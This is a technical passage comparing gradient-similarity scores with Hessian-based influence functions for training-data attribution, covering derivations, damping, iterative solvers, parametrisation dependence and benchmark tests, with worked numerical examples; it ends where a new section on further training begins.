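# Gradient Similarity versus Hessian-Based Influence Functions for Training-Data Attribution

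## The two scores and how they are tested

Training-data attribution scores how much each training example affected a given output of a machine-learning model. Suppose an image classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs classifies a new picture as a cat. An attribution method gives each training photograph a score that is large and positive if the photograph pushed the model towards "cat", negative if it pushed the model away, and close to zero if it made little difference. The new picture is called the query.

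The direct way to get these numbers is to delete one photograph, retrain the model and measure how its prediction for the query changes. Doing this for every photograph takes 50,000 further training runs, so researchers estimate the numbers from the model they already have. The simplest estimate, the gradient dot product, compares the direction in which training on a photograph would move the model's parameters with the direction in which training on the query would move them. The influence function makes the same comparison but corrects it for the curvature of the training loss. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to study outliers in regression, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to deep learning. The correction makes the calculation hard, and researchers disagree about how much it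 improves the estimate.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers written θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z, here a photograph with its label. A classifier that gives the right label a high probability has a low loss. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all N training examples small:

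J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Here, g is the gradient of a training example's loss and q is the gradient of the query's loss, both at the trained parameters.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of J and describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. A small move raises the training loss sharply in some directions and barely changes it in others. The eigenvalues of H measure this curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

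### Scores that use gradients alone

The gradient dot product is

q · g

The dot product q · g, where q and g are the loss gradients of the query and the training example, estimates how training on that example affects the query's loss. One step of gradient descent on the training example, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the query's loss by approximately −η(q · g). A positive dot product therefore means that a step on the training example also lowers the loss on the query.

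Gradient cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the two vectors:

(q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine similarity between two gradients runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on their directions. Length matters because examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, warn that gradient-based scores tend to rank the highest-loss training examples first, so much that all queries from one class get nearly the same list. Normalising the gradients is one defence, but it also discards any information their length carried about how strongly each example affected the model's parameters.

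Both scores look at a single set of parameters. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the whole of training. It starts from an ideal piece of bookkeeping: if training uses one example per step, credit each step's drop in query loss to the example behind that step. The credits then add up exactly to the total fall in query loss between the start and the end of training. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version, TracInCP, approximates the sum from a handful of saved checkpoints:

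TracIn = Σₖ ηₖ (qₖ · gₖ)

Here qₖ and gₖ are the two gradients at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate around that point. On a small digit classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate of each step's loss change and the real change, so the linear approximation added little error. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. Late in training the loss flattens and its gradients shrink, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step score better than the last one did. This result also applies to the gradient dot product, because TracIn with only the last checkpoint is that dot product times a constant.

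The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues expect the practical formula to keep its form under other optimisers, but Hammoudeh and Lowd think it would have to change significantly to match momentum or Adam, the optimisers that most large models use.

### Deriving the influence function

Training gives every example the same weight, 1/N. The influence function measures the effect on the query of giving one example, z, slightly more weight. Koh and Liang derive it by a Taylor expansion. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) uses the slightly shorter derivation that follows.

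Add a small extra weight ε to z, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new objective:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the trained model, while ε = −1/N cancels the weight of z, which is equivalent to removing it from the training set.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. So for every ε near zero, θ(ε) satisfies the stationarity condition

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

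Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The first term gives H θ′(0), where θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight. The second gives g, plus a term with a factor of ε that vanishes. Hence

H θ′(0) + g = 0, and so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹g

The chain rule does the rest. The query's loss changes with ε at the rate q · θ′(0) = −qᵀH⁻¹g. Removal means ε = −1/N, which gives

change in query loss when z is removed ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

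The constant 1/N does not affect the ranking, so most papers drop it and call qᵀH⁻¹g the influence score. A positive score means that removing the photograph would raise the loss on the cat picture, so the photograph was helpful. The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign from the upweighting step, so their raw score is positive for harmful examples. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives the gradient dot product.

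Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training points to the removal of z. If g points in a direction where the training loss is nearly flat, removing z can shift the parameters a long way because the rest of the data do little to hold them in place. Where the loss curves sharply, a gradient of the same size shifts them much less.

Computing H⁻¹q first means that this computationally intensive step, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP), is needed only once per query. Each training gradient then requires just one dot product with the result, though searching a whole training set still requires the gradient of every example.

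### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires a training loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and a model that has converged to its minimum. A strictly convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so it has only one best set of parameters. The derivation also assumes that H is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive, so that H has an inverse. Convergence ensures that the stationarity condition holds at ε = 0. Logistic regression with a regularisation term satisfies all these conditions.

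Deep networks do not satisfy the assumption that training ends at a unique minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good minima. H may then have no inverse, and θ(ε) is no longer uniquely defined. Practitioners also stop training before convergence, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. When H is inverted, these eigenvalues flip the sign of their directions' contributions to the score. Koh and Liang trained a network of only 2,616 parameters for 500,000 iterations, and it still had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite.

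Hammoudeh and Lowd summarise a 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and colleagues that splits the gap between influence scores and actual retraining into five parts. The three most important arise because the formula describes a small adjustment to an already trained model whereas retraining starts from scratch, because the damping term described below changes the problem, and because the model has not converged. The other two come from the linear approximation and the numerical solver. Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP) exactly would remove only the solver's error, so whether better curvature estimates improve attributions at all is an open empirical question.

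### Replacing the Hessian: GGN and damping

The usual repair begins with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. A network turns parameters into outputs, and the loss turns outputs into a number, so the curvature of the whole has two sources. The Hessian splits accordingly into H = G + R, with

G = (1/N) Σᵢ DᵢᵀBᵢDᵢ

where Dᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is the GGN. It keeps the curvature of the loss and treats the network as if its outputs were linear in the parameters. The remainder R contains the network's own curvature, and the GGN drops it.

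Dropping R improves stability, because G has no negative eigenvalues whenever the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. R has the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs as a factor, so it is close to zero when the model fits almost every training example. When the model fits less well, R may hold real information that is lost by dropping it. Hong and colleagues point out that optimisation researchers came to prefer G largely for its numerical behaviour, which does not show that R is irrelevant to attribution.

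G can still have eigenvalues of zero, so practitioners add a positive constant λ to its diagonal. This is damping, and it gives the form of the influence function that most deep-learning papers compute:

qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g

Damping replaces each eigenvalue σ with σ + λ. If λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies by 0.0999 instead of 0.1 in a steep direction with σ = 10, and by 99 instead of 10,000 in a flat direction with σ = 0.0001. Damping thus acts almost entirely on the flat directions, which the inverse amplifies most. Hammoudeh and Lowd call λ problematic to tune, since there may be no ground truth to tune it against, and the calculation can diverge if λ is too small.

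### Solvers and curvature estimates

Inverting the damped matrix directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so nobody does this for large networks. The main alternatives are as follows.

Conjugate gradients is an iterative solver that computes the iHVP by minimising a quadratic function. It needs only Hessian-vector products, not the full Hessian, and for one example such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. However, each iteration passes over the whole training set, and the solver works poorly with the noise from sampling small batches.

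LiSSA is an iterative solver that works with small batches. It uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1−a) + (1−a)² + …, and adds one term per iteration. It can need thousands of iterations. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after T iterations with step size α acts like extra damping of roughly 1/(αT).

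EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the GGN with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Unlike K-FAC, it then re-estimates the eigenvalues from data. The same fit is reused for every query, which allowed Grosse and colleagues to score training text for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. However, EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computation cannot remove.

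TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network by a linear model in its gradients and compresses those gradients by random projection. It then applies a standard attribution formula for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero. TRAK belongs with the methods that use curvature because its formula contains an inverse matrix built from the projected gradients and, as Park and colleagues note, the single-model version also follows from an influence function with the GGN.

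### One score, several names

Papers use different names for these scores. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) write Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos in *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution, and place both in the TracIn family. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) calls the dot product Inner Product, or IP. Wang and colleagues note that the dot product is also called "Hessian-free".

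| Score | Formula | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | q · g | Grad-Dot, Inner Product (IP), Hessian-free influence |
| Gradient cosine similarity | (q · g) / (‖q‖ ‖g‖) | Grad-Cos |
| TracIn | Σₖ ηₖ (qₖ · gₖ) | TracInCP for the checkpoint version |
| Influence function | qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g | IF, often with the solver or curvature estimate attached, as in EKFAC-IF |

Two of these labels are misleading. Readers can tell whether the gradients were normalised only from the formula, not from a name such as GradSim. Hessian-free influence ignores the Hessian entirely, but "Hessian-free optimisation" is an older training method that uses Hessian-vector products at every step and only avoids writing out the full matrix.

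### How researchers test the scores

No one can directly measure a photograph's true influence, so each test measures a proxy instead. The proxies differ enough that the ranking of methods can change from one test to another.

Leave-one-out retraining is the test closest to the derivation. It removes one training example, retrains the model, and compares the actual change in the query's loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang ran this test for logistic regression on handwritten digits. They removed, one at a time, the 500 examples with the largest predicted effect on one misclassified image, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes. The test is much less informative for deep networks, because the effect of one example among thousands is tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Deng and colleagues trained 5,000 leave-one-out models for logistic regression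 and another 5,000 for a small neural network on the same kind of data. Every method beat chance on the logistic regression, but none worked on the network.

Pruthi and colleagues also object to the test in principle. If the training set contains two copies of the same cat photo, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both score near zero even if the model learned the answer from them. TracIn would credit both, because it divides the fall in loss over training among the examples.

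The starting point of the second training run matters too. For their unconverged network, Koh and Liang continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from random ones, which keeps the new model close to the old. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses such further training, suitably adjusted and averaged, as the gold standard when only the final model is available. It measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which is a separate question from how training produced that model.

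The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests attribution scores by removing many examples at once. Park and colleagues define it using random subsets of the training data. For each subset, the method's prediction is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The actual output comes from running a model trained on that subset alone on the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs across subsets, which depends only on rank order.

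This toy example has four training photographs, A to D, and three subsets of two. Method X gives the photographs scores of 3, 1, −1 and 0; method Y gives them 2, 3, −1 and 0. The last column shows how strongly each retrained model predicts "cat" for the query.

| Subset | Method X predicts | Method Y predicts | Retrained model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2.0 |
| A, C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.5 |
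| B, D | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0.9 |

Method Y puts the subsets in the right order, so its LDS is 1. Method X swaps the last two. With three items the Spearman formula is 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between predicted and actual rank, so method X scores 1 − (0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would not change its LDS.

Real evaluations are much larger. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five models on each to average out random variation, and took the mean LDS over 2,000 queries. Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune 1,000 models for a single experiment on the language model GPT-2. The test also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite work showing that summed influence scores tend to understate the effect of removing a coherent group of examples, though they still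 rank groups well. LDS measures rank correlation, so it can be high even when the predicted sizes of effects are wrong.

Attribution scores for language models can be tested by how well they retrieve known source documents. Researchers pick a fact that the model can reproduce, mark the training documents that contain it, rank all candidate documents by attribution score and check how near the top the marked ones come. Park and colleagues, for instance, used this test on a language model with 300 million parameters. The test needs no retraining, but a document that contains a fact is not always one the model learned it from. A plain text search such as BM25, which ranks documents by weighted word overlap with the query, can find documents that contain the fact without using any information about the model.

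Label-error detection tests a method without separate queries. Researchers corrupt a known share of the training labels, often 10 per cent, train a model on the result and compute each example's self-influence, which is its score with itself as the query. For the gradient dot product, this is the squared length of the example's gradient. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", the model can learn little about that label from the other photographs. It has to learn the label mostly from that one example, so the example's self-influence should be high. A good method therefore ranks the corrupted examples first.

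Gradient cosine similarity performs very differently on these tests. Deng and colleagues point out that the cosine of any vector with itself is 1, so every training example has the same self-influence and the ranking is no better than random. In the same benchmark, cosine similarity beat chance on LDS for both the logistic regression and neural networks.

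## Why the dot product is an influence function with an identity Hessian

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it is its own inverse. Putting I in place of H in the influence score qᵀH⁻¹g gives

qᵀI⁻¹g = qᵀg = q · g

which is the gradient dot product. Both *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* and Wang and colleagues describe the dot product this way, except that Wang and colleagues substitute the identity for the damped GGN instead of the exact Hessian.

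An identity Hessian means that the training loss has the same curvature in every direction, like a round bowl. Real training losses curve more in some directions than in others. The error this assumption introduces depends on how much the curvature varies and on which directions the gradients point in.

### Both scores in the Hessian's eigenbasis

H is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues σ₁, σ₂, …, and these vectors can serve as a new set of axes. Let qᵢ and gᵢ be the components of the two gradients along vᵢ. Multiplying a vector by H⁻¹ divides each of its components by σᵢ, so

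q · g = Σᵢ qᵢgᵢ

qᵀH⁻¹g = Σᵢ qᵢgᵢ / σᵢ

Both scores multiply the two gradients' components along each eigenvector of the Hessian and add up the products. The dot product weights these products equally, while the influence function divides each one by the curvature in that direction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) describes the influence function as a dot product in a distorted space, where the flattest directions count most.

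The rescaling can also be applied to the gradients themselves. If we divide each component of both gradients by √σᵢ, which is known as whitening, their ordinary dot product is the influence score. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) applies whitening to TRAK, using the covariance matrix of the model's features as H. An influence function is therefore a dot product in whitened coordinates, where H is the identity.

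### A two-parameter example

Take a model with two parameters, a query and two training examples, a and b. The Hessian and the three gradients are

H = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1), a = (10, 0), b = (0, 2)

where diag(100, 1) is the matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The eigenvectors are just the two parameter axes, and the loss curves a hundred times as sharply along the first as along the second.

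| Score | Example a | Example b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1×10 + 1×0 = 10 | 1×0 + 1×2 = 2 | a |
| Exact influence | 10/100 + 0/1 = 0.1 | 0/100 + 2/1 = 2 | b |

Removing a training example shifts the parameters by roughly H⁻¹g/N, which is (0.1, 0)/N for a and (0, 2)/N for b. The order reverses because removing b moves the parameters twenty times as far as removing a, although a's gradient is five times as long. The rest of the training data constrain the first parameter much more tightly than the second.

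Normalising the gradients does not recover the right order. The gradient cosine similarity is 0.71 for both examples, because each gradient makes an angle of 45 degrees with the query's.

The sign of a score can also change. A third example with gradient (10, −2) has a dot product of 10 − 2 = 8 but an exact influence of 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, so it is helpful by the first measure and harmful by the second.

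### What damping does to the ranking

With damping λ, the two scores become 10/(100 + λ) for a and 2/(1 + λ) for b. They are equal when

10(1 + λ) = 2(100 + λ), or 8λ = 190, or λ = 23.75

Above 23.75, example a comes first again, as it does under the dot product.

| Damping λ | Score of a | Score of b | a divided by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 23.75 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 |
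| 100 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00020 | 4.95 |
| Dot product | 10 | 2 | 5 |

As λ grows, both scores shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches the ratio of the corresponding dot products. Multiplying the damped score by λ preserves the ranking and makes the weight on direction i equal to λ/(σᵢ + λ). *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) uses this form. The weight is close to 1 where the curvature is far below λ and close to 0 where it is far above. When λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are close to 1, so the rescaled score is approximately the dot product.

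*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that the damped inverse corresponds to training with an added penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the current solution, which stops the parameters from moving far in flat directions. When the penalty is very strong, giving an example extra weight ε moves the parameters by about −εg/λ, which is one gradient step on that example with learning rate ε/λ.

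### What an unfinished solver does

Iterative solvers produce the same effect without anyone choosing it. LiSSA looks for the vector u = H⁻¹q. Klochkov and Liu show that its updates are stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function of u, which without damping is ½uᵀHu − q · u. Leaving out the sampling noise, each step with step size α is

u ← u − α(Hu − q)

Start from u = 0. The first step gives u = αq, so the score after one step is α(q · g), the dot product times a constant. Every further step adds one term of the Neumann series. After T steps the component of u along vᵢ is

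uᵢ = α[1 + (1 − ασᵢ) + … + (1 − ασᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹] qᵢ

where the exponent T − 1 counts steps. Summing the geometric series gives

uᵢ = qᵢ × [1 − (1 − ασᵢ)^T] / σᵢ

In a steep direction, the power (1 − ασᵢ)^T vanishes after a few steps and the factor multiplying qᵢ settles at the correct 1/σᵢ. In a very flat direction the factor is still close to αT, whatever the curvature. Wang and colleagues replace the power with the exponential exp(−αTσᵢ) and then approximate the whole factor by

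1 / (σᵢ + 1/(αT))

which has the same two limits. This is the inverse with damping of 1/(αT), the step size times the number of steps, inverted. If the user has already set a damping of λ, the total is about λ + 1/(αT). *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* gives the same approximation and traces it to earlier work on spectral regularisation.

In the two-parameter example with α = 0.009, the score of a after T steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1^T), and the score of b is 2 × (1 − 0.991^T).

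| Steps T | Score of a | Score of b | Implicit damping 1/(αT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 111 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.036 | 56 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

One step gives exactly the dot product's ranking and its ratio of 5 to 1. The order flips at step six. The implicit damping approximation puts the flip one step early, because the damping falls below the critical value of 23.75 at step five, when a is still narrowly ahead.

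The solver's starting point matters too. Wang and colleagues note that public implementations usually start from the query gradient instead of zero, so the score is the plain dot product before the solver takes any steps. In the example, the solver starts at (1, 1) and the correct answer is u = (0.01, 1). The second component happens to be correct already because the flat direction has a curvature of exactly 1. A single step then gives scores of 1.09 and 2, which are in the right order. If the flat direction had a curvature of 0.01, the second component would have to grow from 1 to 100, which would take far longer.

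A second-order method with heavy damping, or with an iterative solver stopped before it converges, corrects for curvature in high-curvature directions but stays close to the dot product in low-curvature ones. Two papers can therefore both report results for "influence functions" while applying quite different amounts of curvature correction. If a benchmark finds little difference between an influence function and a dot product, the influence function it tested may have been mostly a dot product.

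### Curvature in real networks

How close a method is to first-order depends on the size of λ relative to the eigenvalues, so it is hard to judge from λ alone. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest and average eigenvalues of the GGN for five public models, and used a damping of 5 to illustrate how to set up the solver.

| Model | Parameters | Average eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Most directions that can exceed 5 |
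|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 0.0013 | 270 | 2,900 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25 million | 0.00082 | 470 | 4,100 |
| OPT (text) | 1.3 billion | 0.0000093 | 780 | 2,400 |
| Llama-1 (text) | 7 billion | 0.0000057 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Mistral (text) | 7 billion | 0.000082 | 5,600 | 115,000 |

The last column gives an upper bound on the number of eigenvalues above 5. The average eigenvalue times the number of parameters is the sum of the eigenvalues. Since none of them is negative, the number above 5 can be at most that sum divided by 5. For OPT, this is at most 2,400 directions out of 1.3 billion. With λ = 5, the damped influence function shrinks the contributions of those directions by half or more and gives nearly all the others almost the same weight as the dot product does.

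The same estimates show how slowly an unpreconditioned solver converges along flat directions. Wang and colleagues require the step size to stay below 1/(largest eigenvalue + damping), so after T steps the implicit damping is at least the largest eigenvalue divided by T. Lowering the implicit damping to the average curvature would take about 205,000 steps for ResNet-18 and about 280 million for Llama-1, while typical runs use a few thousand.

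Setting λ = 5 can still make a difference, because gradients are not spread evenly over the directions. For a classifier, the GGN equals a kind of variance of the gradients, so Klochkov and Liu expect training gradients to lie disproportionately in the steep directions. A few thousand directions can then supply most of a dot product, and suppressing them can change the ranking a good deal.

Klochkov and Liu suggest that in a language model the steep directions represent what most text has in common, such as sentence structure and general coherence, while flatter directions represent more specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, then compared every pair in OPT using both gradient cosine similarity and an influence score normalised in the same way, with λ = 5. Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike under cosine similarity than under influence, so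 applying the inverse made the paraphrases stand out more clearly. They liken this to TF-IDF, a search weighting that discounts words found in many documents, and prove that for a very simple bag-of-words language model the influence function is a form of TF-IDF. Twenty sentences are a small sample, and the experiment measures resemblance between texts, not whether one sentence would change the model's output on another.

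### When the two rankings agree

The two scores rank the training examples in the same order if the curvature is the same in every direction that the gradients occupy. If that curvature is c, each influence score is the dot product divided by c. Only the query's gradient has to meet this condition, because a direction in which the query has no component adds nothing to either score. In the example above, a query gradient of (1, 0) would give the same ranking under both methods for any set of training examples.

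Large damping also produces agreement eventually, for any finite set of examples whose dot products all differ. How large depends on the spread of the curvature. Suppose the query and each training gradient point the same way, or at least never oppositely, along every eigenvector. The damped influence of an example then lies between its dot product divided by the largest damped eigenvalue and its dot product divided by the smallest. So two examples keep their order whenever the ratio of their dot products exceeds

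(σ_max + λ) / (σ_min + λ)

In the example, the ratio of the dot products is 5, and (100 + λ)/(1 + λ) falls below 5 once λ exceeds 23.75. Without the condition on signs, this guarantee fails, as the third training example showed.

The two scores give similar rankings only if the curvature is similar across the relevant directions, and a convex loss can lack this. The two-parameter bowl above is convex, but the order reverses there. Convexity is sometimes taken as the dividing line, and a toy experiment in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* seems to support that. With logistic regression on two linearly separable clusters of points, the scores had a near-perfect correlation and almost the same order. With a small neural network on interlocking half-moons, they diverged.

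### Dependence on parametrisation

The same model can be written down with different parameters. In the example, replace the first parameter θ₁ with ψ₁ = 10θ₁, as if switching from centimetres to millimetres. A setting of ψ₁ = 30 gives exactly the model that θ₁ = 3 gave before. By the chain rule, first derivatives with respect to ψ₁ are a tenth as large and second derivatives a hundredth as large:

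H = diag(1, 1), q = (0.1, 1), a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2)

The change of units takes the dot products from 10 and 2 to 0.1 and 2. This reverses the ranking, although the model, the data and every prediction are unchanged. The exact influences are still 0.1 and 2, and the dot products now equal them because the new units happen to make the Hessian the identity.

The general rule comes from Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old, with inverse J⁻¹ and transposed inverse J⁻ᵀ. A gradient g becomes J⁻ᵀg, and at a minimum the Hessian becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹. Substituting these into the influence function gives

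(J⁻ᵀq)ᵀ (J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹)⁻¹ (J⁻ᵀg) = qᵀJ⁻¹ · JH⁻¹Jᵀ · J⁻ᵀg = qᵀH⁻¹g

Every J cancels. The dot product becomes qᵀJ⁻¹J⁻ᵀg, in which nothing cancels unless J is a rotation or reflection.

The proof requires a stationary point because a nonlinear change of parameters adds a term to the new Hessian that is proportional to the gradient of the training loss. This term vanishes at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. A change of units adds no such term, so in that case the result holds at any point.

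Damping breaks the invariance. In the old units, a ranks first when λ = 50, but in the new units b ranks first for every λ. Damping adds the same constant to each diagonal entry of the Hessian, so its effect depends on the choice of units, just as the effect of using the identity matrix does.

In practice, networks that make the same predictions can have differently scaled weights, and therefore different gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows this in the attention layers of a Transformer, where the output depends on the query and key projection matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c changes no prediction, but it divides the first matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the second's by c. Some compression methods rescale weights this way. In 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim ranked attention heads by gradient size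 before and after such rescalings, and the median overlap between the two top-three lists was one head. In the most extreme pruning test, pruning the same model according to the two rankings gave accuracies of 51 and 95 per cent. Kim did not rank training examples, but the dot product between two examples' gradients is a sum over the same parameters, so rescaling them can change it too.

The case for influence functions here has two limits. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that the rule for how gradients rescale holds for the loss on the data but fails once training also penalises large weights, because rescaling a pair of matrices changes the penalty. Without such a penalty, changing c leaves the loss constant, so at a minimum the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in that direction and cannot be inverted. The undamped score, which would be invariant, then cannot be computed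 in its plain form. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) finds a related limit for the natural gradient, a training direction that also multiplies the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. When a model has more parameters than it needs, this direction is no longer invariant on the parameter space, though the paper argues that it is better to check the effect on the model, since many different parameter changes have the same effect.

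Kristiadi and colleagues observe that an inner product between gradients always involves a choice of metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and that people usually use the identity without saying so, then forget it when they change coordinates. The identity in the training coordinates is the right choice for predicting what a gradient step on an example would do, because ordinary gradient descent takes its steps in those coordinates and would follow a different path in others. The dot product's dependence on coordinates is a fault when the question is about the finished model, regardless of which coordinates describe it.

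### Whether a bad inverse is worse than none

Everything above assumes that H is known, but *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* argues that for deep networks it is not known well enough to be worth inverting. H is large and can have negative eigenvalues, and the error in an approximate inverse is hard to measure. A small λ may leave the matrix without a usable inverse, while a large one reduces the method to roughly the dot product. The paper acknowledges that the dot product may get the size of an effect wrong, but argues that it reliably distinguishes helpful examples from harmful ones, which is what most users want to know.

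The two-parameter example shows how inverting the Hessian magnifies errors. If the estimate of each eigenvalue is too low by 0.9, which is less than 1 per cent of the largest, the steep eigenvalue falls from 100 to 99.1 and the score of a rises only from 0.1 to 0.101. But the flat eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.1, which raises the score of b from 2 to 20. If the error were 2 instead, the flat eigenvalue would be estimated as −1 and b would seem harmful. The dot product ranks a and b in the wrong order, but errors in the curvature estimate can't make it worse because it doesn't use one.

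Li and colleagues call this magnification spectral amplification. On the features of a ResNet-18, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue was above 100,000. When they measured changes to the data by ordinary distance, they could not certify that any pair of training examples would keep its TRAK order. When they measured distance in the whitened space, they could certify 68.7 per cent of pairs. These are worst-case guarantees, so a ranking that cannot be certified may still be correct. Li and colleagues regard TRAK's actual scores as accurate.

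Practical results also support this. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss Arnoldi, a method that keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which the inverse Hessian shrinks most. In principle this discards the most important part of the score, yet Arnoldi's developers found that keeping the directions that dominate the inverse worked worse. In the half-moons experiment, where 20 of the 200 training points had wrong labels, influence scores mixed the mislabelled points with the good ones, while the dot product separated them. The dot product was therefore better at finding wrong labels, but the experiment did not include retraining the network without each point, so it does not show which score was closer to the true effect of removing a point.

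Wang and colleagues reply that a poor inverse makes influence functions look less reliable than they are. Several published comparisons computed influence functions with LiSSA and sometimes found them worse than dot products, but LiSSA is hard to tune and converges slowly in directions where the loss is flat, so the failures may come from the solver. In their own experiments with ASTRA, a solver that uses EK-FAC to speed up convergence in those directions, influence functions predicted the results of retraining better as the inverse became more accurate. The damped GGN, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends, avoids negative eigenvalues. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) drops the inverse without assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. It samples parameter settings near the trained model and measures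 how the losses vary together across them. Despite the name, this method still uses the shape of the loss, since the samples spread further where the loss is flat.

The reply seems right about what the failures establish. The identity is also a curvature estimate, with no sampling error but possibly a very large bias, so a noisy estimate of the true curvature can do worse than the identity even when curvature matters. But someone choosing a method has to use the estimates that exist, and the dot product's weak point is easier to recognise. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* warns that the dot product can fail when a model is far from trained and its gradients are still unstable. To separate the value of curvature from the quality of the estimate, an experiment has to hold the model and gradients fixed and vary only the matrix between the gradients, as Hong and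 colleagues do.

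## Predicting small changes near the trained model

The gradient dot product and the influence function both come from approximations that hold close to one set of parameters, so they are most likely to succeed at predicting the effects of small changes to a finished model. Two groups have tested such predictions and ranked the methods in opposite orders. Wei and colleagues continue ordinary training and find that the dot product predicts the early results better than influence functions do. Grosse and colleagues optimise an objective that keeps the model close to its trained state, and find that the dot product does worse than two influence-function methods. The two groups differ mostly on what counts as a small change.

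### Further training with and without one example

Wei and colleagues consider someone who downloads a model from a site such as Hugging Face and has its training data, but has no checkpoints and cannot repeat the training. That person can still train the model further and see how it changes.

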